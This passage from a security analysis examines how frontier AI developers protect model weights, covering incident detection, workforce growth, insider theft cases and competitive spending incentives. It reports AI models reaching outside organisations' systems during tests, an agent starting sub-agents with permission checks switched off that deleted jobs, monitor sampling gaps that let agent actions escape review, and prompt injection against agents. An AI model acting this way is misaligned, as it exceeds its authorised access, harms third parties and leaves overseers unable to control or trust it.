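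METR explained that nobody noticed sooner because its staff routinely ran huge evaluations and were used to odd error messages. An internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected, and because the credits were free, there was no bill to attract attention. A thief's traffic could go unnoticed in the same way at a frontier developer, where staff routinely move enormous files.

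METR's second incident came in May, when attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its public systems. During the same period, a faulty public service made some unpublished results from sensitive models reachable in principle. An independent researcher reported the fault, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR had earlier obtained a SOC 2 Type 1 report, which covers only the design of controls.

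Companies that host models for customers are another weak point. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen users' prompts from three such companies for months before researchers discovered the thefts. Hosting companies keep model weights, like prompts, on machines that the model's developer does not control.

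### What 141,000 test runs say about detection

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during security tests. These cases provide unusually precise evidence of how long a developer can overlook unexpected activity, although none of them was a theft.

OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began the review described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 past test runs and found three in which a Claude model had gained access to another organisation's systems, the earliest in April. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that the April case had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

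The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had skipped a set of runs with internet access that included this incident. Staff discovered the gap in August, only because they were assembling records to share with METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

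Anthropic already had the relevant records, and people at OpenAI and xAI had seen or been warned of a problem, so more sensors would not have fixed these failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also relied mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Casar cites OpenAI's report that an internal team saw unauthorised communication in late May and did not escalate it. The warning about xAI's key also reached an employee, who did not pass it on.

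The same partner built the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents took place, and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that one company connected the incidents at all three developers. Shared suppliers are another reason not to treat developers' clean records as independent of one another.

### Do the weights have separate defences?

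Developers can reply that almost none of these incidents came close to exposing the weights. A company may protect its most valuable files strictly even if it is careless with its website. Anthropic states that its internal security did not contribute to the three incidents it disclosed in July, because they occurred in a partner's environment.

Some evidence supports this separation. attacksurfaceai argues that Anthropic's run of incidents shows its baseline security is low, but also credits the company with limiting outgoing traffic and allowing only approved programs to run. Those controls would hinder someone copying weights, but they don't affect whether a web page goes public too early.

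How much an incident should change an assessor's view of a developer's weight defences depends on where it happened. Suppose the assessor thinks the defences are equally likely to be sound or weak. If 60 percent of developers with weak defences and 40 percent of those with sound ones have a publishing accident in a given year, an accident raises the probability of weak defences only from 50 to 60 percent. An unnoticed intruder on the servers that hold the weights would be far rarer at a developer with sound defences. If the rates were 60 and 10 percent, the probability would rise to 86 percent. These figures are guesses, but by this reasoning the Claude Code leak is almost no evidence about how well the weights are protected, and the supplier incidents are somewhat stronger evidence.

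Model weights are also less separate from a developer's general systems than the bank comparison implies. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, after finding that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes make theft harder, but they also imply that until then more accounts had such access than the work required, and that at least some clusters let traffic out unless a rule stopped it. Anthropic made these changes as part of the same effort in which it retired old shared services and expanded its monitoring, so weaknesses in its general systems and around its weights shared some causes.

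Separate defences also do little to speed up detection if one team monitors every system. A developer could answer this objection by publishing which accounts, suppliers and monitoring tools its weight storage shares with the rest of the company. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a lapse elsewhere in the company affects the security of the weights.

### The company that reports most looks worst

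Anthropic appears in this record more often than any other developer, but this does not show that it has the worst security, because public counts also depend on how many incidents a company notices and discloses. Suppose one developer has ten incidents a year, notices eight and publishes six, while another has thirty, notices twelve and publishes one. The first would have six times as many public incidents as the second, despite having a third as many in total.

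Anthropic volunteered much of what outsiders know about its failures. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI published a full technical report on its summer incident, but the public learned of the 2023 intrusion from a newspaper more than a year later. Press interest also distorts the picture, because a leak involving a model that its maker calls dangerous will attract more reporters than the same leak at a less prominent company.

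thezvi found Anthropic's disclosures mildly reassuring overall, having expected mistakes at least as bad, but only on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. If the published failures are a small or flattering selection, the same list is bad news. Nobody outside the company can check which it is.

Disclosing incidents also exposes a developer to more scrutiny. After Anthropic's disclosures, it received a list of further questions from Congress, and Casar called its answers insufficient. The questions were reasonable, but a company that had never searched its old test runs would have had no incidents to disclose and would not have faced them. Counting incidents against developers would therefore reward those that don't look for them.

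A rise in reported near misses can be a good sign. METR (2026) encourages staff to flag possible lapses in confidentiality, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and reviews them. An organisation that starts such a log will record more incidents in its first year than before, without becoming less secure.

### Measures that survive the comparison

Some facts about an incident depend less than others on how much a company discloses. The most useful are how long the incident went unnoticed, who noticed it and whether its cause had occurred before.

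| Incident | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic test run, January 2026 | About seven months | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |
| Anthropic test run, April 2026 | About three months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Prompt theft at three hosting companies | Months | Researchers |
| Labelling contractors' API key | Several weeks | An outside informant |
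| Forum group's use of Mythos Preview | Less than three weeks | Apparently outsiders |
| METR's stolen API key | About three weeks | METR |

An organisation's own staff noticed the problem without outside prompting in only one of these six cases, whereas victims did so in about half of Mandiant's investigations of ordinary companies. Six cases are too few for a serious comparison, particularly if two of them are the same event, but nothing in them suggests that AI developers are better than other companies at noticing intruders.

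Detection times are also biased, because a company that searches its old records will find old incidents, which lengthen its average, while one that never looks will report only those it caught quickly. Anthropic's seven-month case is on the list because the company kept searching. Developers should therefore publish the period and systems they searched along with their detection times, and measure those times from when the problem began. Anthropic's 90-minute response to the contractors' key was fast, but it followed several weeks of access, far longer than a thief would need to copy a model's weights.

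Raw incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because companies differ in size and in what they call an incident. Measures of volume, such as the 512,000 lines of Claude Code or METR's $600,000 in credits, don't indicate how close anyone came to a model's weights. Companies' own severity ratings are no better for comparison unless every company uses the same scale.

Incidents are hardest to excuse when they repeat an earlier cause, because the company has already been warned. METR took its faulty public service offline in May, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. Since the summer, Anthropic has asked partners that test its less restricted models to verify their isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run in real time. If another misconfigured test goes unnoticed for months under those rules, it will be stronger evidence that Anthropic has poor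 control of its suppliers than any of the first four such tests.

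## How rapid growth and staff turnover change security

Certificates, test results and incident records describe a developer as it was in the past, so they go out of date faster at a company that changes quickly. Some frontier developers double in size within a year. Size, speed of growth and turnover affect security differently. A company with more people, machines and suppliers gives a spy more targets to choose from. Faster growth means that more of the staff are new and more of the equipment has not yet been reviewed. Higher turnover means that a larger share of staff leave each year, taking what they know with them.

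A company of 1,000 that replaces 200 people a year would benefit from promptly cancelling the logins of those who leave. A company that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 without losing anyone mainly needs to control what its 1,000 newcomers can reach.

### Headcounts and length of service

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. At a steady pace, that means doubling every eight and a half months, but the actual pace varied. In November 2024, Amodei said the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. A developer can therefore choose to grow more slowly,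 though Anthropic's slowdown didn't last.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees when the Financial Times reported its plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) lists product development, engineering, research and sales among the departments that will grow. OpenAI may not reach this target, and its sales staff should never have access to the weights. Google DeepMind is harder to compare because its parent company, Alphabet, publishes only a group-wide total of about 190,000 people. None of these figures includes suppliers' staff, such as the labelling contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models.

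The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) notes that he inferred this from the company's age and growth, and that Anthropic did not disclose the figure. The headcounts fit his estimate. They last doubled in eight and a half months, so with steady growth half the staff would have joined in that time even if nobody had ever left. Short median tenure at a company growing this fast is therefore not evidence of high turnover.

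The 2025 *State of Talent Report* from the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated how many employees were still at their company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people leave at a constant rate. SignalFire relied on public career profiles, which people may update late or not at all. Its figures cover staff who joined when Anthropic and OpenAI were much smaller, and they don't separate the researchers who work with weights from other staff.

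A large company loses many people even when its turnover is low. If Anthropic still loses 11 percent of its staff a year, nearly 600 people will leave in the next twelve months, well over half the number it employed at the end of 2024.

Some departing staff go straight to a competitor. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) names co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's recruits. A companion list, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), includes a prominent AI researcher from Meta. Both lists feature well-known people, so they show that rivals recruit from one another but not how often.

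### Access matters more than headcount

Most people a developer hires do not need access to the weights. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance per year of compromising each person who does have access, through a bribe, a threat or a stolen login. With *n* such people, the chance that the attacker compromises at least one that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance the attacker gets at least one | Chance the attacker gets at least two |
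|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 96% |

By this calculation, a company could grow from 500 employees to 5,000 and keep the risk at 5 percent, as long as only 50 people had access throughout. A company that hired nobody but let its access list grow from 50 people to 500 would multiply its risk by eight. The last column shows that requiring two people to approve any access to the weights greatly reduces the risk when the list is short, but hardly reduces it when the list is very long. Anthropic has adopted this rule, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

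These figures treat each person's risk as independent of everyone else's. That assumption would fail if an attacker sent the whole staff a convincing fake login page. If people tend to fall for the same trick, the attacker is less likely to compromise anyone than the table shows, but an attack that succeeds is more likely to compromise several people at once, which defeats a two-person rule.

The 0.1 percent yearly risk per person may also change as the list shrinks. A state with only 50 people to choose from can study each of them closely. If that raises the yearly risk to 1 percent per person, 50 people carry the same 39 percent risk that 500 did before. A short list is most useful if the company spends the savings on the people who remain, such as by giving them dedicated laptops and monitoring them closely, which would be much harder to do for 5,000 people than for 50.

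Over time, access lists come to include people who do not need access. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, formerly Twitter's head of security, alleged that about half of the company's employees could reach its live systems and user data. Twitter disputed his account. US prosecutors alleged that Saudi Arabia had already recruited people inside the company, and charged two former employees with acting as its agents. A jury convicted one of them in August 2022. The other, an engineer who had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, had left for Saudi Arabia.

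### New providers, new buildings and AI agents

Growth adds suppliers as well as staff. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors traced several of Anthropic's data-centre deals through the suppliers' filings. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, provides capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. TeraWulf will deliver a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028. If Anthropic runs its models on SpaceX's machines, it needs a way to confirm within ninety days of a cancellation notice that no copy of the weights remains there. Nobody can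 test the Kentucky campus's defences until it is built.

According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. A single weak provider or forgotten copy of the weights can account for most of the total risk.

AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks on their own, add more accounts. An agent repairing a failed training run needs credentials to read files, run commands and perhaps start other agents. One engineer can have many agents working at once. Anthropic wrote that by April 2026 its internal use of agents had reached a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for".

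An attacker can steal an AI agent's credentials or plant instructions in a document that the agent will read. In August 2025 thieves stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them to get into the customer databases of more than 700 organisations. Those organisations had already given Drift access, so the thieves didn't need to deceive anyone there.

Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. According to ai.rud.is's account of the risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. The company did not log this employee's AI use, so it learned of the sub-agents only because the jobs had disappeared, a sign that copying files would not have left.

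Anthropic's monitors now examine a quarter of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the lower rate, an agent that makes 100 requests has an 82 percent chance of escaping review if the monitor picks requests at random. The weights have other protections, including limits on outgoing data, but the monitors have to cover more traffic every month.

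### Evidence from hospitals, hotels and Linux

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of growth and theft. The closest evidence comes from mergers, which suddenly make an organisation larger and more complicated, and from research on software.

Nan Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, compared US hospital mergers with the breaches that hospitals reported to the federal health department between 2010 and 2022. Hospitals had about a 6 percent chance of a breach in the period from a year before their merger closed to a year after, compared with about 3 percent for hospitals that merged at some other time. Comparing merging hospitals with one another is sensible, because hospitals that never merge may differ in many other ways. The period begins before the two sides connect their computers, so the complexity of combining their systems can't be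 the whole explanation. Distracted staff and publicity may also play a part.

A company that buys another can also take on an intruder already inside the acquired company's systems. Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 and discovered in 2018 that an intruder had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014. US officials blamed Chinese state hackers. In an earlier intrusion, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft in the same way, through the device of an engineer who had joined in an acquisition.

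In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) studied the core of a version of the Linux operating system and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known security flaw as files changed by fewer. Some of that difference must come from the files themselves, since the most important ones attract both more developers and more people looking for flaws. In a later study of Linux and the Firefox browser, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) combined developer counts with measures of how complex each file was and how often it changed. Their model identified more than 80 percent of the files with known flaws and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 percent of the others.

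These results support the idea that rapid change creates weaknesses, but none gives a number that an assessor could apply to an AI developer. Hospitals mostly lose patient records to criminals and careless staff rather than to states, and a flaw in Linux may never lead to a breach.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

At Anthropic's average growth rate, the company would be 2.7 times as large a year after an assessment, and at least 63 percent of its employees would be new. If OpenAI met its headcount target, at least 44 percent of its staff at the end of 2026 would have joined since the Financial Times reported that it had 4,500 employees. An accurate ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report can therefore describe a company as it was when it was much smaller.

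A count of the accounts that can read the weights, or a list of the buildings and suppliers that hold them, could be wrong within weeks, while an assessor's view of an encryption design may stay valid for years unless someone breaks the method.

Growth can also overwhelm the people who do the checking. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for roughly a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use longer. The faults affected how models behaved and were unrelated to theft, but a backlog of access requests or supplier reviews could build up in the same way.

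Reassessing a fast-growing developer when its operations change would make more sense than doing so on a fixed schedule. Assessors could repeat the relevant part of the assessment whenever the developer places weights with a new provider, opens a site or doubles the number of accounts that can read the weights. For Anthropic's current expansion, that could mean several partial reviews a year.

### What growth pays for

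Growth also makes good security easier to staff and fund. A 20-person team that tests security by attacking the company's own systems would be 2 percent of a workforce of 1,000 but only 0.4 percent of a workforce of 5,000, while protecting the same weights. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. One percent of the later figure is $163 million, about sixteen times the budget RAND assigns to a standard operation by a leading state.

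A large company can also reassign many people in an emergency. In the security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic could not have reassigned staff on this scale in 2022, when it had fewer than 200 employees, according to Contrary Research.

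New hires can also know more about state attackers than existing staff do. Someone who spent years defending Google or an intelligence agency has seen attacks that staff at a young company have only read about. But this experience doesn't help right away, because even an expert must first learn where the copies of the weights are and which exceptions to the rules earlier staff allowed.

### Linwei Ding and Google

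Court cases against two engineers show what departing staff can take and how long employers can take to notice. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the federal indictment, he began copying confidential material in May 2022. He pasted it into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account over Google's network. This helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors put the total at more than 2,000 pages.

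The documents described Google's AI chips, a specialised network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model. The charges do not include theft of model weights. While still at Google, Ding accepted a senior role at one Chinese start-up and founded another.

Google noticed more uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It searched its own records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun nineteen months before. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China.

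In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. It doesn't require that the government ordered the theft or received anything, so the verdict doesn't establish that either happened. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. The jury rejected that defence, but an assessor should still worry about access that broad.

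### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former employee, in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI, having sold about $7 million in xAI shares. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August while reviewing its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting that week that he had taken files. The complaint describes the material as cutting-edge AI technology, a description that does not specifically mention the weights of Grok, xAI's model.

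In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the employer while a case proceeds and is not a final ruling on whether anyone stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI. The same judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

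If xAI's account is accurate, it noticed the copying within 17 days, much faster than Google did, but both companies found out only after the files had gone. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme have found that insiders who steal intellectual property often do so within about a month of leaving, so companies have good reason to review the recent activity of anyone who resigns. Such a review would have caught the copying that xAI alleges. It would have had to go back more than seven months to find even the last of Ding's main uploads, and many companies keep logs for only 90 days.

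### What leavers know

Controls that protect weights do little to protect documents like Ding's. Two thousand pages of text and diagrams might fill a few hundred megabytes, less than the 1 gigabyte a month that RAND's suggested quota would let a researcher export. A model the size of Kimi K3 is thousands of times larger.

Researchers can carry ideas to a new employer in memory, without copying a file. Someone who spent six months on an approach that failed can save a new employer those six months in one conversation. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that such human weaknesses made it highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs, to obtain research ideas. The law offers limited help. Trade secret rules cover specific confidential information but leave people free to use their general skills, and California, where many frontier developers are based,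 does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining competitors. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to such agreements for up to a year.

Former employees can still help a state steal weights, because they know how the defences work. An engineer who has left may remember which test server holds an old copy, which manager approves requests without reading them and which alarms everyone ignores. A state could pay for that knowledge even after the developer cancels the engineer's login, so the developer has to fix the weaknesses that former employees know about. It should also look for keys, scheduled programs and agents that are still active under their names.

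The head of security usually knows the most about a company's security weaknesses. When that person leaves, the company may also lose someone with enough authority to delay a product launch. In November 2022, Twitter's chief information security officer, chief privacy officer and chief compliance officer all resigned within about a day, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces an order on Twitter's privacy practices, responded that it was following events "with deep concern".

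Ordinary turnover in these jobs is also high. A 2020 survey for the internet company Nominet found that security chiefs stayed for an average of 26 months. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company would grow more than eightfold in that time. An assessor should recheck the previous answers when the security chief changes, especially on who can refuse an unsafe request from another department. The change is not in itself a sign of decline, since the successor may be better.

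### What vetting can and cannot find

Vetting means checking people before they get access, and sometimes again later. An ordinary employer might confirm a candidate's identity, past jobs and criminal record. For a government clearance, investigators also examine debts, foreign contacts and travel, and interview people who know the candidate.

Even basic background checks are worth doing well, because people working for states apply for jobs. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check, but who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4 noticed when the new laptop began loading malware, and cut it off within half an hour. US prosecutors also found that North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 300 American companies with the help of a woman in Arizona, who kept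 their laptops in her home. A developer hiring hundreds of people a month has less time to catch an impostor.

Vetting is much weaker against people who decide to steal secrets after they are hired. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow for years from inside the CIA and the FBI, were American-born and had the highest clearances. Repeated checks help a little, but Ames passed two lie detector tests while he was spying.

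Because spies are rare, screening for them also produces many false alarms. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the US National Research Council (2003) imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The council considered the accuracy it assumed in this example optimistic.

Those false alarms, and the suspicion before any test, would fall heavily on foreign-born staff. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. A developer that excluded these researchers would lose much of its talent, some of it to the country it was worried about. US law also generally bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and limits discrimination by citizenship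 unless a law or government contract requires it.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative gives some idea of the harm. It ran from 2018 to 2022 and pursued economic espionage, but it also charged academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of those cases collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and university scientists are not employees of AI companies, but the figures are high enough to take seriously.

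Defenders of strict vetting reasonably reply that China in particular can pressure people through relatives who still live there. That is a real risk, and the person under pressure is a victim of it. It is a reason to offer staff a confidential way to report threats, which only works if they trust their employer not to dismiss them for speaking up.

A private company may be unable to carry out the strictest checks on its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel among the measures for their top two levels, and warn that some of these may require government help. Such measures would be very hard to impose on a workforce of 5,000, but are more realistic for the few people who can access the weights. A test as inaccurate as the one in the National Research Council's example would wrongly flag about 800 people out of 5,000, but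 only about eight out of 50, few enough that a developer could hear from each of them before deciding anything.

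## How competition affects spending on security

A developer that lets only 50 closely vetted people access its weights makes work harder for everyone else on its staff. Rivals without such limits may release better models sooner. Competition could therefore lead developers to spend too little on security even if their managers take theft seriously.

If three premises are true, competition will lead each developer to spend less on security than developers and the public would prefer. The first is that strong security slows research. The second is that a company that skips it gains ground on one that doesn't. The third is that much of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model.

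### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each choose between strong security, which stops most state operations, and basic security, which stops only criminals. The amounts below are invented but could stand for billions of dollars.

- Strong security costs a company 4 in equipment, staff and slower research.
- If only one company has strong security, it loses another 3 in business to its faster rival, which gains 3.
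- A company with basic security can expect to lose 2 from the theft of its own weights.
- That theft also costs the other company 4, for instance by helping a foreign competitor of both, and costs the public 10.

| | B has strong security | B has basic security |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong security | A −4, B −4 | A −11, B +1 |
| A has basic security | A +1, B −11 | A −6, B −6 |

A is better off by 5 with basic security whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose basic security, and each loses 6, while the public, which has no say, loses 20. If both chose strong security, each would lose only 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

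A chooses basic security because strong security would cost it 7 (4 directly and 3 in lost business) and prevent only 2 of its own losses. Strong security would also prevent losses of 14 to other people. If A had to bear the whole loss of 16 itself, it would pay for strong security whatever B did. Ending the rivalry would not change A's decision, because A would still have to spend 4 to save itself 2. In this example, rivalry changes A's decision only if A's own loss from a theft is between 4 and 7. The result therefore depends mainly on the premise that most of the harm falls on others.

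The table also counts the two thefts as separate harms, but if A and B have similar models, a state needs to steal only one of them. A's strong security therefore does the public little good while B's remains weak, and even a public-spirited company has little reason to strengthen its security first.

### What it costs to go beyond SL3

Public sources on moving from SL3 towards SL5 mostly list the burdens and give few prices. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. She said the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. These measures could slow the development of new models.

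Developers would spend the money on shielded buildings, special hardware, trusted suppliers and guards, but lost computing capacity could cost more than any of these. If isolation and encryption left 5 percent of Anthropic's computing capacity unused, the company would waste about $500 million of the nearly $10 billion it now spends each quarter.

Preparing security controls would take two to three years under Nevo's proposed government programme, and using them would then take time every day. A developer whose research runs 10 percent slower falls 1.2 months further behind each year, and a 25 percent slowdown sets it back three months a year. Those losses are large if the leading companies are only a few months apart.

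Stricter security would also affect staff who work near the weights. They would have to give up personal devices at SL4 and accept supervision at SL5. Researchers who study models' inner workings would lose the unrestricted access that their software now needs, and might move to a company with looser rules. attacksurfaceai advises developers to survey their employees before designing stricter controls, and to offer security staff support such as counselling and flexible working.

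Companies have already inconvenienced their employees somewhat to improve security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays reports that OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Some improvements are less disruptive. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which, as attacksurfaceai points out, is one of RAND's SL4 measures. The company also limits outgoing traffic, but it does so through its network, while SL4 requires the limits to be in hardware.

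Weak controls can also slow research. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in July, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. The incidents involved models acting without permission, not theft, but limits on credentials and outgoing traffic help against both. The first premise is therefore convincing for the isolation that SL5 requires, but much less convincing for the next few steps beyond SL3.

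### Do rivals gain by spending less?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support international tools for slowing development together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive similarly warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

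Good security can also win business, since large customers ask for certificates and audit reports. But a bank that uses Claude mostly wants its own data kept private. A thief who copied the weights would not get the bank's messages, and the bank could go on using the model. Customers also have no easy way to tell SL3 from SL4, so they are unlikely to pay extra for the difference. Governments are a partial exception because they care about harm to the public and can make security a condition of a contract, as Congress has told the Department of Defense to do.

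Competition for recruits may also encourage spending on security. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei on asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says the other companies become much more interested in that practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates name whatever practice they think will get them hired. Strict security is also an awkward selling point because recruits would have to work under it.

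Rivals can reduce the cost of security by sharing methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole (2026) reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that the forum has also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

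Sharing could change the outcome in the two-company example. If common tools cut the direct cost of strong security from 4 to 1 and the lost business from 3 to 0.5, strong security would cost 1.5 and save its owner 2, so each company would choose it without any agreement. The forum is far from producing savings on that scale. Its $10 million, allocated over nearly three years, is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Those rules would be a greater obstacle to agreeing on how fast to develop models than to exchanging warnings.

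### Who bears the cost of a theft?

Model weights are valuable, so their owners have ordinary commercial reasons to guard them. Anthropic's owners now include public shareholders. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds of the company's November stock market listing at $81 billion, the largest on record. In its filing, the company warned investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs, and that states and competitors could pressure its staff.

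Developers' commercial motive to protect their weights is strongest against thieves who would compete with them or publish the model. Anthropic would lose customers if anyone could download Claude, but almost none if a state used a stolen copy in secret. The harm would fall on people who rely on the hospitals, banks or ministries that the state then attacked. A developer's own losses could therefore be smallest when the thief is a state, although states are the most expensive attackers to stop.

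A state might also pass the weights to its own AI companies. That would hurt the developer more, but competitors in the same country, like company B in the example, would share the damage.

Courts could shift more of the loss to the developer. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough by itself. After a secret theft, a victim would first have to trace an attack to the stolen model. And no company can pay more than it owns, so others would still bear most of the loss from a large enough disaster.

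### Spending and plans

If developers did bear most of the risk, their security budgets should roughly match the dangers they describe. In December 2026, Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the NSA and former deputy national security adviser at the White House, pointed to a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

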